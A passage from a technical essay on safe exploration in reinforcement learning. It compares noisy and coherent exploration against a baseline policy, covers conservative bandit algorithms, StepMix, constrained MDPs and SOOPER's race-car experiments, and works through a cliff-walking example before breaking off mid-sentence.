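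The *largest probability ratio* handles rare disasters better. If the exploring policy makes no trajectory more than c times as likely as the baseline does, its expected damage is at most c times the baseline's, even if nobody has worked out what the damage might be. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out this result, which comes from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. For example, if the baseline does an average of $10 of unforeseen damage per episode and c is 10, the exploring policy does at most $100 on average. The ratio gives no limit if the exploring policy takes an action that the baseline never takes.

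The guarantee holds only if unforeseen benefits do not offset unforeseen damage in the baseline's average. For example, a baseline that does a million dollars of damage in half its episodes and a million dollars of good in the other half has an average damage of zero. A policy that always does the damage is only twice as likely to do it as the baseline, yet it costs a million dollars in every episode.

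The probability ratio and the amount of probability moved can give different answers about which of two changes is larger. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two changes in how likely a language model is to produce a given word. Raising a probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 but moves very little probability. Lowering one from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81 but moves 19 percentage points. They prefer to limit the probability moved because they want stable training. For safety, which change matters more depends on what the actions do. If the rare action causes 1,000 units of harm, the first change raises its expected harm from 0.01 to 1, while the second may add none if the alternatives are safe.

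None of these three measures depends on whether the departures are consecutive. A policy that takes B at steps 1 to 5 is exactly as far from the noisy baseline, by all three measures, as one that takes B at steps 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. But the first might walk off a pier, while the second has nine chances to turn back after each wrong step.

A fourth useful measure is therefore the *longest unbroken run of departures* from the baseline. Keeping this run short limits accidents that take several wrong steps in a row, as long as the baseline brings the agent back between runs, but it doesn't protect against a hazard one step away.

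| | Noisy policy | Committed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any departure in 50 steps | 92% | 100% |
| Average number of departures | 2.5 | 50 |
| Longest unbroken run | one step or none in 89% of episodes | 50 steps |
| KL divergence from the noisy baseline | 0 | about 150 nats |
| Largest probability ratio to the noisy baseline | 1 | about 10⁶⁵ |

The chance that the noisy policy departs from the baseline five times in a row, starting from a given step, is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A run of five occurs in about one in 73,000 episodes. Noise therefore makes the policy depart often, but rarely for many steps in a row.

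*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a method that keeps departures from a baseline policy short. It adds small amounts of random noise to the baseline's trajectories, such as those of a robot near a cliff or a helicopter in flight. When a risk function detects that the agent has entered an unfamiliar situation, the baseline steers it back. Without noise, the agent never crashes but also never improves. Adding more noise helps it find new behaviour but makes damage more likely.

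Coherent exploration is meant to take an agent further from the baseline policy than random action noise does. After 50 fair coin tosses between a step left and a step right, an agent is typically about 7 squares from where it started, while one that keeps to a single direction is 50 squares away. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that changes its policy only at the start of an episode can evaluate the long-term effects of the change. If the new policy is harmful, the agent has to go through those effects to observe them.

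### A bomb that costs 1,000

On a grid with N = 20, a diver who presses buttons at random has about a one in a million chance of reaching the chest on any dive, and about a 0.1% chance of opening it in 1,000 dives. A diver who uses posterior sampling opens it after about 20 dives on average. The same factor of 2^N that slows the random diver's search for treasure also protects her from a bomb. She is protected only because she is so unlikely to open the chest, so she would almost certainly miss a treasure too.

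Suppose the bomb's penalty is 1,000 instead of 1. A sensible diver would become much more careful, but posterior sampling doesn't change. It selects policies "according to the probability they are optimal" (Osband and colleagues, 2013), and that probability depends on how likely the chest is to hold a bomb, not on how bad the bomb is. At even odds, the diver therefore heads for the chest in half her episodes with either penalty. Her average reward for opening it is about zero when the penalty is 1 and about −500 when it is 1,000.

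An agent that weighed the stakes would ask how many episodes it has left in which to profit from a discovery. Suppose there are n, including the present one, and ignore the cost of learning which button is which. If the chest holds treasure, opening it is worth 0.99 in each of the n episodes. If it holds a bomb that costs C, the diver loses C + 0.01 once and stays away afterwards. At even odds, opening it pays if

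$$\tfrac12\,(0.99\,n)-\tfrac12\,(C+0.01)>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n>\frac{C+0.01}{0.99}$$

Two episodes are enough for C = 1, but the diver needs more than about 1,010 for C = 1,000. Posterior sampling would send her to the chest with the same probability in her last episode, when she could no longer use what she learned. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* acknowledges this insensitivity to time (Thompson sampling is the older name for posterior sampling). Its example is a gambler who plays a slot machine with many arms while waiting for friends, and who will leave before there is time to try every arm. The gambler does better to stick with the best arm found early, but Thompson sampling keeps exploring.

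The difference grows as treasure becomes less likely. If the diver believes the chest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding treasure, posterior sampling still sends her there about once in 1,000 episodes. With the high-penalty bomb, an agent that weighed the stakes would take that gamble only if it had about a million episodes left.

An agent that takes all of this into account is called Bayes-optimal. In their 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues treat it as the gold standard and acknowledge that their own method generally falls short of it. They use random draws because the computation needed for a Bayes-optimal policy grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

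The regret bounds for posterior sampling don't remove the difficulty, because they are proportional to the range of possible rewards. A bomb with a reward of −1,000 makes the permitted regret hundreds of times larger. A newer guarantee has a similar gap. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that when an agent chooses repeatedly among independent options, each of which changes only when chosen, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as the best possible policy. The proof came from an early version of GPT-5.6. A mistake here is any choice other than the best option, so setting off a bomb counts the same as passing up a small prize. The best possible policy may also make many mistakes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that Thompson sampling makes few.

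Posterior sampling can even choose a risky option more often when the danger is greater. *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent choosing between a high road, which gives a total reward of exactly 1, and a low road, whose total reward is uncertain. The agent's beliefs about the low road form a bell curve centred on zero, and it takes that road if a random draw from the curve exceeds 1. This happens 16% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and 46% of the time if it is 10. But the wider curve extends as far towards bad outcomes as good ones, so the worst 2.5% of possibilities start at about −20 instead of −2. The paper presents this response to uncertainty as a strength because it directs exploration to where the agent is likely to learn something useful, which is true when the only thing at stake is reward the agent can earn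 back.

Posterior sampling can also fail to use a safe source of information. Suppose the diver could lower a camera for a small fee and look inside the chest. She never does, because she follows the best policy for a sampled world in which she already knows what the chest holds, and in that world the fee would be wasted. The tutorial has an example with the same structure. One of k ordinary actions gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and a special action gives a smaller reward that reveals which ordinary action is the winner. Thompson sampling never takes the special action. With k = 100, it tries about 50 actions on average before it finds the winner, though taking the special action once would have identified it.

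Designers can fix some of this. The tutorial suggests excluding any action whose expected reward, given the agent's current beliefs, falls below a set level. With the level at −1, the diver could still open the chest whose bomb carries a small penalty, but not the one whose bomb carries a large penalty. An excluded action can become available again if the agent learns something encouraging from similar actions. If there is only one chest and it is excluded, the diver has nothing similar to learn from and will never open it. The rule also depends on her beliefs being accurate. If she wrongly puts the chance of a bomb at one in 1,000, she will calculate an expected reward close to zero, and the chest won't be excluded.

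### Places the baseline has never visited

An agent that samples among hypotheses explores where those hypotheses disagree. The heads of a bootstrapped ensemble tend to disagree most in states where the baseline collected no data, because their estimates there still depend on their random initial weights. One head may rate such a state highly while another rates it poorly.

When a head has several unknown options to choose from, its errors no longer cancel out, because the agent follows the option with the highest estimate. Suppose there are ten options, and the error in each estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten errors is then about 1.5 on average. The agent therefore tends to set off towards the unknown place whose value is most overestimated. This is how the method is supposed to work. In their 2017 paper, Osband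 and colleagues explain that the randomness often makes estimates too high, and that this induces exploration.

Coherent exploration becomes dangerous when data is missing for a reason. A helicopter pilot's flight records contain no steep dives near the ground because pilots avoid such dangerous maneuvers. The ensemble treats this gap like one that arose by chance. If the records include no crashes, no training example lowers any head's estimate of a dive's value, and some heads will rate a dive above level flight. If the agent selects one of those heads, it will keep the helicopter in the dive, because it follows the same head until the episode ends.

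An epsilon-greedy agent lacks the same data, and its estimate can be just as wrong, but it has only one estimate. If that estimate rates the dive poorly, the agent will dive only through noise, whereas an ensemble of ten heads has ten chances to include one that rates the dive highly. If the single estimate rates the dive well, the epsilon-greedy agent dives too, and its noise makes little difference.

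Disagreement among the heads can also serve as a warning. On Atari games, Osband and colleagues found that all ten heads agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones. They suggested that counting the heads' votes could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. Their evidence came from videos of the heads playing several games, and they didn't test the idea in a setting with hazards. Bootstrapped DQN also doesn't count votes while it explores, because it follows one head and ignores the other nine. The agent has information that could stop a dangerous plan, but a designer would have to add a rule that uses it.

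### As the data build up

Defenders of deep exploration can reply that its dangers are temporary. Posterior samples become more alike as evidence accumulates, and eventually they all lead to the same behaviour. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* notes that the frequency of exploratory actions falls to zero as the agent settles on the best one. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) analyses this process mathematically. The agent chooses each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, given the evidence, so its current probability of choosing an action equals the average of its possible later probabilities. The diver goes for the chest with probability 1/2 until she opens it, and afterwards with probability 1 or 0, each of which was equally likely. A probability with this property can't keep swinging back and forth for ever.

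With ε fixed at 0.1 in the 50-step example, the agent departs from its policy 2.5 times per episode, however much it has learned. Over 10,000 episodes, that makes 25,000 departures. A committed explorer that took B throughout 20 episodes and then never took it again would make 1,000, a total the noisy agent passes after 400 episodes. Designers usually reduce ε over time, which narrows the gap, but the schedule depends on elapsed time rather than on what the agent has learned. The agent may therefore stop trying an action that it has never properly tested.

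This reply works well when each departure does a little damage, such as wear on a gearbox or an annoyed customer, because then the total matters, but it works poorly when a single event does most of the harm. The diver's samples agree about the bomb only after she has set it off, and if the bomb kills her, she has no later episode in which to use what she learned. The reply also assumes that the world stays the same. If it keeps changing, the tutorial advises the agent never to stop exploring, so the long excursions continue too.

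Another reply is that an epsilon-greedy agent adds its random actions to the policy it currently rates best, which may no longer resemble the original baseline. Suppose learning raises the agent's estimate for B above its estimate for A. With ε still at 0.1, the agent then takes B 95% of the time and A 5% of the time. It now departs from the original baseline on 47.5 of the 50 steps, on average, and the chance of five departures in a row starting at a given step has risen from 3 in 10 million to 77%. It is about 132 nats from the noisy baseline where it began, not much less than the 150 of the committed policy.

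If B really is better, this is successful learning. But the estimate may be wrong, and noise that rarely carries the agent more than a step or two gives it little chance to discover a danger further along the new route. The agent then reaches that danger by exploiting its estimate rather than by exploring. Posterior sampling can drift too, since all its samples may come to favour B. The comparison between the two methods therefore holds only for the behaviour that exploration adds to a given policy, not for changes in the policy itself.

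Limiting the size of each update does not prevent a policy from drifting far from the baseline over many updates. Many training methods for language models keep each new version of a policy within a *trust region*, a small distance from an earlier version. Qi and colleagues explain that this limit controls how far an update moves the policy from the one that generated the latest data. If each update can shift the probability of an action by at most one percentage point, the agent can still go from taking B 5% of the time to 95% of the time in 90 updates. A designer who wants exploration to stay near the original baseline has to measure the distance from that baseline at every update.

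## The case for deep exploration tied to a baseline

A designer can also limit how much reward the agent loses by departing from the baseline, without limiting how far it departs. The agent may then follow a plan for many steps, as deep exploration requires, but it has to return to the baseline before its losses exceed an agreed amount. Researchers first worked out how to do this for problems where actions don't affect later states, then found it much harder for problems where they do.

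### Saving up for exploration

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects a different design would earn more. But the company needs cash, so its total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the current design would have earned by then. This is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among the same options and no choice affects what happens later.

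One of the options is the baseline, with an average reward of μ₀ per round. If I_s is the option chosen in round s, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up, then after every round t

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

The *budget* is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1. The requirement then rises by 0.45 a round, so each round of the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget, and 100 rounds add 5. A round that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so a budget of 5 covers 11 such rounds, or 100 rounds of an option that earns 0.4. An option that earns 0.45 or more uses none of the budget.

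The agent doesn't know beforehand which kind of option it is trying, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a range of plausible averages for each option. It first picks the option with the highest plausible average, the usual optimistic rule. It then checks pessimistically whether the budget would stay above zero if all the alternatives it has tried, and the one it is about to try, were as bad as the data allow. If so, it tries the option. Otherwise, it plays the baseline for a round to build up the budget.

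The obvious alternative is to save first and explore later. The agent plays the baseline until its savings cover the worst losses that an ordinary learning algorithm could run up. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a term. With K alternatives and n rounds, its regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

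where L is a logarithmic factor. Take four alternatives and a million rounds, and ignore constants and logarithms. Regret is then about 2,000 without any constraint, 40,000 if the agent saves first, and 2,080 with Conservative UCB. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid an added cost of this order. If an adversary sets the rewards, their method pays a penalty proportional to 1/(αμ₀)², or 400 in the example, and they don't know whether a better method exists.

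In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to problems like online advertising, where the best option depends on the customer. They proved that the total reward lost by being conservative stays constant however long the agent runs. Their co-author Benjamin Van Roy also wrote several of the main papers on deep exploration with Osband.

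In practice, these algorithms often play the baseline for much longer than the constraint requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compared Conservative UCB with a version that could check the constraint exactly. That version had almost the same regret as an agent with no constraint, so nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from cautious estimates. The researchers tightened the estimates and let the agent pick any option that met the constraint when its first choice was too risky. Regret falls further if a manager checks the constraint only every few days, because the agent then has time to make up for bad choices.

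### When one action leads to the next

In a bandit problem, the effects of a bad action end with the round. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a sequential problem, an action can look safe for one step and still lead to a state from which the agent can no longer meet the constraint.

Suppose the agent has saved a budget of 5, as before, and considers a step that earns nothing. That step uses only 0.45 of the budget, but it leads to a place where the baseline policy also earns nothing for the next 20 steps. Together, the 21 steps would use 21 × 0.45 = 9.45, nearly twice what the agent has saved. Returning to the baseline doesn't help at first, because the baseline builds up budget only in the places where it normally operates.

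It is not obvious how to define the constraint. Garcelon and colleagues chose to compare the baseline with the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the agent has used so far. If the constraint instead used the agent's actual rewards, even the best possible policy might violate it through bad luck. Comparing long-run averages avoids this, but allows the agent to do badly for a long time at the start. Averaging over everything that the learning algorithm might have done is sensible in principle, but the agent has only one run and can't estimate that average from it.

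Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds this constraint to UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm that Osband and Van Roy compared with posterior sampling. Before each stretch of learning, it computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of the reward from that policy and all earlier ones. If that estimate satisfies the constraint, it runs the optimistic policy; otherwise, it runs the baseline. Its regret over T steps grows with √T, as it does without the constraint. However, the number of steps it spends on the baseline may also grow with √T, whereas in the bandit problem this number hardly grows.

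The proof assumes that the world is *ergodic*, which means that every policy, however bad, eventually gets from any state to any other. This rules out traps, so the theorem doesn't apply to a diver who dies when the bomb goes off. The bound also grows with the time that the slowest policy needs to get from one state to another, which can be very long. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a method could do without these conditions.

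One experiment simulated a warehouse where a manager decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned about 94% of the best possible long-run average reward. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, while plain UCRL2 violated it for a significant share of the time. UCRL2 learned faster, partly because it could try very poor policies early on.

Episodes make the problem easier. If the agent always returns to the same starting point, each episode works like one round of a bandit problem, and the number of episodes in which it follows the baseline grows only logarithmically.

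These methods need a model of the world, which is hard to build for a robot with continuous movements. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, avoid the model by reusing records of earlier episodes. They estimate a new policy's reward before running it by giving more weight to the episodes it would have been likely to produce. This fails if the new policy does things that no earlier policy did, so to estimate the losses, their proof again assumes a limit on distance, in this case on how far the policies' trajectory probabilities can differ.

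### Mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy

If a safety constraint covers only average reward, an agent may offset a few terrible episodes with 100 careful ones. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore require the policy's expected reward to stay above a fixed floor in every episode. They argue that a robot learning to walk should avoid damage on each attempt, which a good average doesn't ensure.

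Savings from earlier episodes are now useless, so their algorithm, StepMix, has to combine caution and exploration within one episode:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its data and computes an optimistic policy.
2. It builds a series of candidate policies. Each follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy from there to the end, with h running from 0 to H.
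3. For each candidate, it computes the lowest expected reward that the data still allow.
4. It finds the smallest h for which this lower bound reaches the floor. If that is h = 0, it runs the optimistic policy from the start. If no candidate reaches the floor, it runs the baseline.
5. In all other cases, it mixes the candidate it found with the slightly bolder one that leaves the baseline a step earlier, so that the lower bound of the mixture equals the floor.

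Suppose the floor is 8. Following the baseline for 12 steps guarantees 8.3, and following it for 11 steps guarantees only 7.8. These two candidate policies differ only at step 12, where StepMix takes the optimistic action with probability (8.3 − 8)/(8.3 − 7.8) = 0.6. The agent follows the baseline through step 11, makes this random choice at step 12, and follows the optimistic policy from step 13 until the end of the episode. StepMix therefore randomizes at only one step, and the exploration that follows is coherent.

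The same arithmetic shows how a floor limits the diver on the grid. Suppose the floor is −0.1. Her baseline is to go left, which earns 0. Once she knows which button is which, any candidate that starts with the baseline goes left on the first square and can't reach the chest. The only other candidate heads straight for the chest and could earn as little as −1.01. To stay above the floor, she can go right on the first square in only about 10% of dives, so she reaches the chest after about 10 dives. If the bomb subtracts 1,000 from her return, she can go right in only about 1 dive in 10,000.

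A floor makes her explore less often when more is at stake, which posterior sampling does not. She also keeps the main advantage of deep exploration. Even with the worse bomb, she needs about 10,000 dives to reach the chest on a grid with N = 50, far fewer than a dithering diver needs. But if the chest holds the bomb, she will eventually set it off, and the floor only makes this unlikely in any one episode.

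Li and colleagues also present a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, which randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If the baseline guarantees 9, the optimistic policy guarantees 4 and the floor is 8, EpsMix runs the optimistic policy in one episode out of five. The average guarantee is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, but the agent may earn only half the floor in episodes that use the optimistic policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is the less conservative of their two algorithms. The two don't differ on the diver's grid, because the first step there decides the whole episode.

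Both algorithms have regret of at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A+H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right)\right)$$

over K episodes, where Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy and κ is how far the floor lies below the baseline. The first term is the best that any algorithm can achieve without a constraint. The others barely grow with K, so in the long run the constraint costs almost nothing. Early on, it can cost a lot. Halving κ quadruples the part with 1/κ².

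In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, neither algorithm violated the constraint in any of ten runs. Both also worked with a baseline learned from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes. These problems are tiny, and three-step episodes leave little room for deep exploration.

### Giving harm its own budget

In all these methods, harm means lost reward, so an agent can make up for a collision by arriving early. A *constrained Markov decision process* records costs separately from rewards and limits the expected total cost of an episode, so high rewards can't compensate for costs above the limit.

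*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, October 2026) analyses an algorithm for this setting called S-OPS. At the start of each episode, S-OPS chooses at random between the baseline and an exploratory policy, then follows that policy until the episode ends. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, the baseline costs at most 9 and the exploratory policy might cost as much as 19. Running the exploratory policy in 10% of episodes keeps the expected cost within 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 9 = 10. If the baseline cost at most 5, the agent could explore in about 36% of episodes.

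A very cautious baseline therefore allows more exploration than one that only just meets the limit. Zuo and Stradi use this in a second algorithm, MA-OPS. It first looks for a policy that stays further below the limit than the baseline does, without breaking the constraint on the way, and then uses that policy as its new baseline. If m is the original baseline's margin below the limit, M the largest margin that any policy can achieve and T the number of episodes, its regret is at most

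$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{M}+\frac{1}{mM}\right)$$

compared with √T/m for S-OPS. For m = 0.1, M = 2 and a million episodes, that is about 505 instead of 10,000, leaving out other factors. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on how this bound depends on T and the two margins, apart from logarithmic factors.

The constraint holds in every episode, but only on average over the random choice of policy at the start. In the example with the limit of 10, the agent spends one episode in ten following a policy whose cost may be 19. S-OPS does this deliberately, because it can learn whether an exploratory policy meets the limit only by running it.

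Researchers have also tried to constrain posterior sampling. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) adds pessimism about costs and proves that the total violation, though still possible, stays bounded up to logarithmic factors however many episodes the agent runs. When no policy can meet the limits in a sampled model, the algorithm in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sends the agent along the shortest path to chosen target states to collect more data. This helps it eventually find a good constrained policy but does not protect against violations while the agent is still learning.

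### SOOPER

SOOPER, an algorithm published by Wendl and colleagues in January 2026, is the most complete attempt to combine deep exploration with a baseline. It works with continuous actions and neural networks, and it determines at every step whether the agent may keep exploring.

SOOPER learns a model of how the world responds to actions. In practice the model is an ensemble of neural networks, and the spread of their predictions, σ, measures how uncertain the model is. Before each action, SOOPER estimates what it would cost to take the action and then follow the baseline for the rest of the episode:

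$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Here c is the cost of each step and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives later costs less weight. The term with λ adds a penalty for uncertainty, so the estimate is deliberately too high. The agent may take its exploratory action at step t only if

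$$\underbrace{\sum_{i<t}\gamma^{i}c_i}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\gamma^{t}Q_c(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d$$

where d is the budget for the episode. Otherwise the baseline takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4, ignoring the discount. It considers an action after which following the baseline would add a cost of 3, with an uncertainty penalty of 2. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action. The next action would lead to less familiar states, where the penalty is 5. The total would be 12, so the baseline takes over before the agent reaches them.

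This rule keeps the expected cost within the budget because each check includes the cost of having the baseline finish the episode from wherever the action leads. If the next exploratory action fails the check, the baseline takes over with enough budget left to finish. Wendl and colleagues prove by induction over the steps that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget d in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the true world lies outside the model's plausible range.

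The agent plans its exploration in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. It optimises the predicted reward plus a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. The bonus draws the agent towards distant places where it can learn, so it can follow a coherent plan for as long as the budget allows. The bonus also gives the agent a reason to collect data near the best policy, even if the reward there is poor. The uncertainty penalty may at first make that policy look too dangerous, and the agent can only lower the penalty by collecting this data.

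These simulated episodes end as soon as the baseline would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the baseline whenever it can safely earn more by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, the agent kept running up high costs in two tasks, because its training included no signal that it had triggered the baseline.

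Over N episodes, SOOPER's regret is at most of the order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the world from the data it might collect. If Γ grows slowly, as it does for very smooth and predictable worlds, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But Γ enters with a high power. If it grows as fast as the seventh root of N or faster, the bound no longer shows that the agent learns anything. Earlier methods of this kind guaranteed a good policy at the end of training, however poorly the agent performed on the way, so a bound on the total regret was new.

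### From simulation to a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained each baseline policy in a simulator whose physics differed from those of the test environment. They compared SOOPER with three other methods, using five random seeds. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in every task, and in each task, no other method that met the limit earned clearly more reward.

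The next experiment used a real remote-controlled race car that receives commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The baseline came from a physics-based simulator of the car, and the learning took place on the car itself. Over five seeds, the car ended up earning about twice the baseline's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. Another experiment with the car used a baseline trained on roughly ten minutes of recorded driving instead of the simulator, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

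The choice of baseline affected how fast the agent learned. In one task, an agent that fell back on braking was safe, but it learned to find a small goal more slowly than an agent that fell back on a policy already trained to find larger ones. Unlike braking, a good baseline can take the agent to places worth exploring.

More pessimism, set by a larger λ, made the agent keep to the limit more reliably but reduced its reward somewhat. The agent still met the limits when Wendl and colleagues randomly disturbed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range in either direction, although their theory covers a different kind of noise.

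*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same university as the SOOPER paper and shares several of its authors. Vignola and colleagues argue that methods like SOOPER are often too cautious and need careful tuning of their bonuses. Their algorithm draws several plausible worlds and accepts a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of them. This makes the agent more careful than posterior sampling, which acts on a single draw. The algorithm also replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of information that each episode must yield, so the agent explores only when its preferred policy would teach it too little.

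### What the guarantees depend on

All of these guarantees require the agent to have some knowledge before it starts. Vignola and colleagues write that without it the problem of safe exploration is generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe in a completely unknown world. Designers may not have this knowledge in the cases that worry them.

SOOPER depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Its theory assumes that the true world always lies within the model's margins of error, which it derives from a known limit on how irregular the world can be. Nobody knows this limit exactly for a real car, and the practical version relies on disagreement within an ensemble, whose members can all make the same mistake. If their training data contains no crashes, they could all predict zero cost everywhere, just as the heads of bootstrapped DQN can all predict zero reward.

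Vignola and colleagues calculate that the number of sampled worlds their theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a random draw has a 13.5% chance of being close enough to the truth in each variable, an agent with six variables needs about 490,000 draws to be 95% sure that at least one is close in all of them. With 12 variables, it needs about 80 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer draws were enough in their experiments, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover that result.

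The baseline also has to work from any state that exploration reaches. An autopilot that has only flown level, or a human mentor who has never practised a dive, may be unable to pull out of one. Wendl and colleagues assume a baseline that keeps costs low from every state. If this assumption fails, their switching rule still offers some protection. When the model correctly predicts that the autopilot would crash from a dive, the estimated cost exceeds the budget and the agent doesn't dive, so a weak baseline makes the agent explore less. But if the model wrongly predicts that the autopilot would recover, the agent may dive and then hand control to a policy that can't pull out.

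SOOPER also relies on the world being smooth, so that driving slightly faster than before shows what would happen at a slightly higher speed still. But if nothing outside the diver's chest indicates what is inside, the estimated cost of opening it always includes the bomb. If the bomb's cost exceeds the budget, the diver would turn back every time under SOOPER and never find the treasure. Under StepMix, she would occasionally open the chest and risk the bomb. A designer has to choose between these outcomes, because without information about the chest, no method can both rule out the bomb and find the treasure.

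A budget only limits the harms that the cost function includes. In the race car's cost function, hitting a tire has a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena has a fixed cost. A light touch therefore uses little of the budget, which is sensible for a toy car among tires but would not be for a car among pedestrians. A cleaning robot whose cost function covers only collisions could put its wet mop in a socket without using any of its budget.

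Even with a complete list of harms, the limits discussed here allow rare disasters because they apply only to averages. If a disaster costs 1,000 and the budget is 1, the agent can cause a disaster in one episode out of 1,000 and stay within the limit. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 episodes is about 63%. The guarantee's "high probability" refers to the chance that the model's margins are right, so it doesn't limit how much costs vary from one episode to the next.

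The designer could set the cost of a disaster at a million, which would lower the permitted frequency to one in a million. But showing with 95% confidence that the policy is that safe would take about three million episodes without a disaster, if the agent used experience alone. That is too many for SOOPER, which has to rely on its model instead. Its theory also sets the uncertainty penalty in proportion to the largest possible cost, so a higher cost for disasters would keep the agent closer to the baseline until it had much more data. The race car experiment used five seeds and measured average costs, which is good evidence about ordinary collisions but very little about events that happen once in a million runs.

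Finally, most of these methods reset after every episode. The race car returns to the start with a new budget, so a limit of 10 per episode allows an expected cost of 10,000 over 1,000 episodes. The methods also assume that the car is undamaged at the start of each episode. Wendl and colleagues list limits that hold with high probability in particular states and learning from a single run without resets as open problems.

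## Whether action noise is really safer

How much harm an agent does by staying close to its current policy depends on how close that policy comes to danger. The worry about coherent exploration assumes that this harm is small. In cliff walking, a standard textbook example, noise can do a lot of damage even though the policy is perfectly safe without it.

### Walking along a cliff

The task uses a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Every ordinary step loses the agent 1 point. Stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and puts it back at the start, and the episode ends only at the goal. The shortest path takes 13 steps: one up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down.

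Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has learned this path. It picks a random action on a tenth of its steps, and on an exposed square one of the four actions leads off the cliff, so its chance of falling there is 0.1/4 = 0.025. It passes eleven exposed squares, namely the start and the ten squares along the edge. If we ignore the detours that other random moves cause, the chance that an episode includes a fall is

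$$1-(1-0.025)^{11}\approx 0.24$$

This agent follows its own policy on 92.5% of steps and still falls in about a quarter of episodes. It has to pass the same squares again after each fall, so it can fall more than once in an episode. It averages about 0.32 falls per episode, or 3,200 in 10,000 episodes. More experience doesn't reduce this rate as long as ε stays the same. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the share of episodes with a fall to 2.7%, but it also slows any learning the agent still has to do.

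Another kind of agent never acts at random and tries an unknown action only because the result might be good. In a deterministic world, it can learn from one fall to avoid that action on that square. Only eleven combinations of square and action in the grid lead off the cliff, so this agent falls at most eleven times, however long it runs. The noisy agent passes that total after about 35 episodes on average.

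However, the deliberate agent may have several of its falls in the first episode, so it can look like the more dangerous of the two in a short trial. It also has to survive a fall to learn from it. Its advantage shrinks if the edge gives way only sometimes, because it may then need many falls to judge each square.

### Why Q-learning keeps to the edge

Whether the noisy agent walks along the edge at all depends on how it learns. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both adjust the estimate Q(s, a) a little after every step, but towards different targets. With r for the reward, s′ for the next state, α for the size of the adjustment and γ for the discount on later rewards, they are

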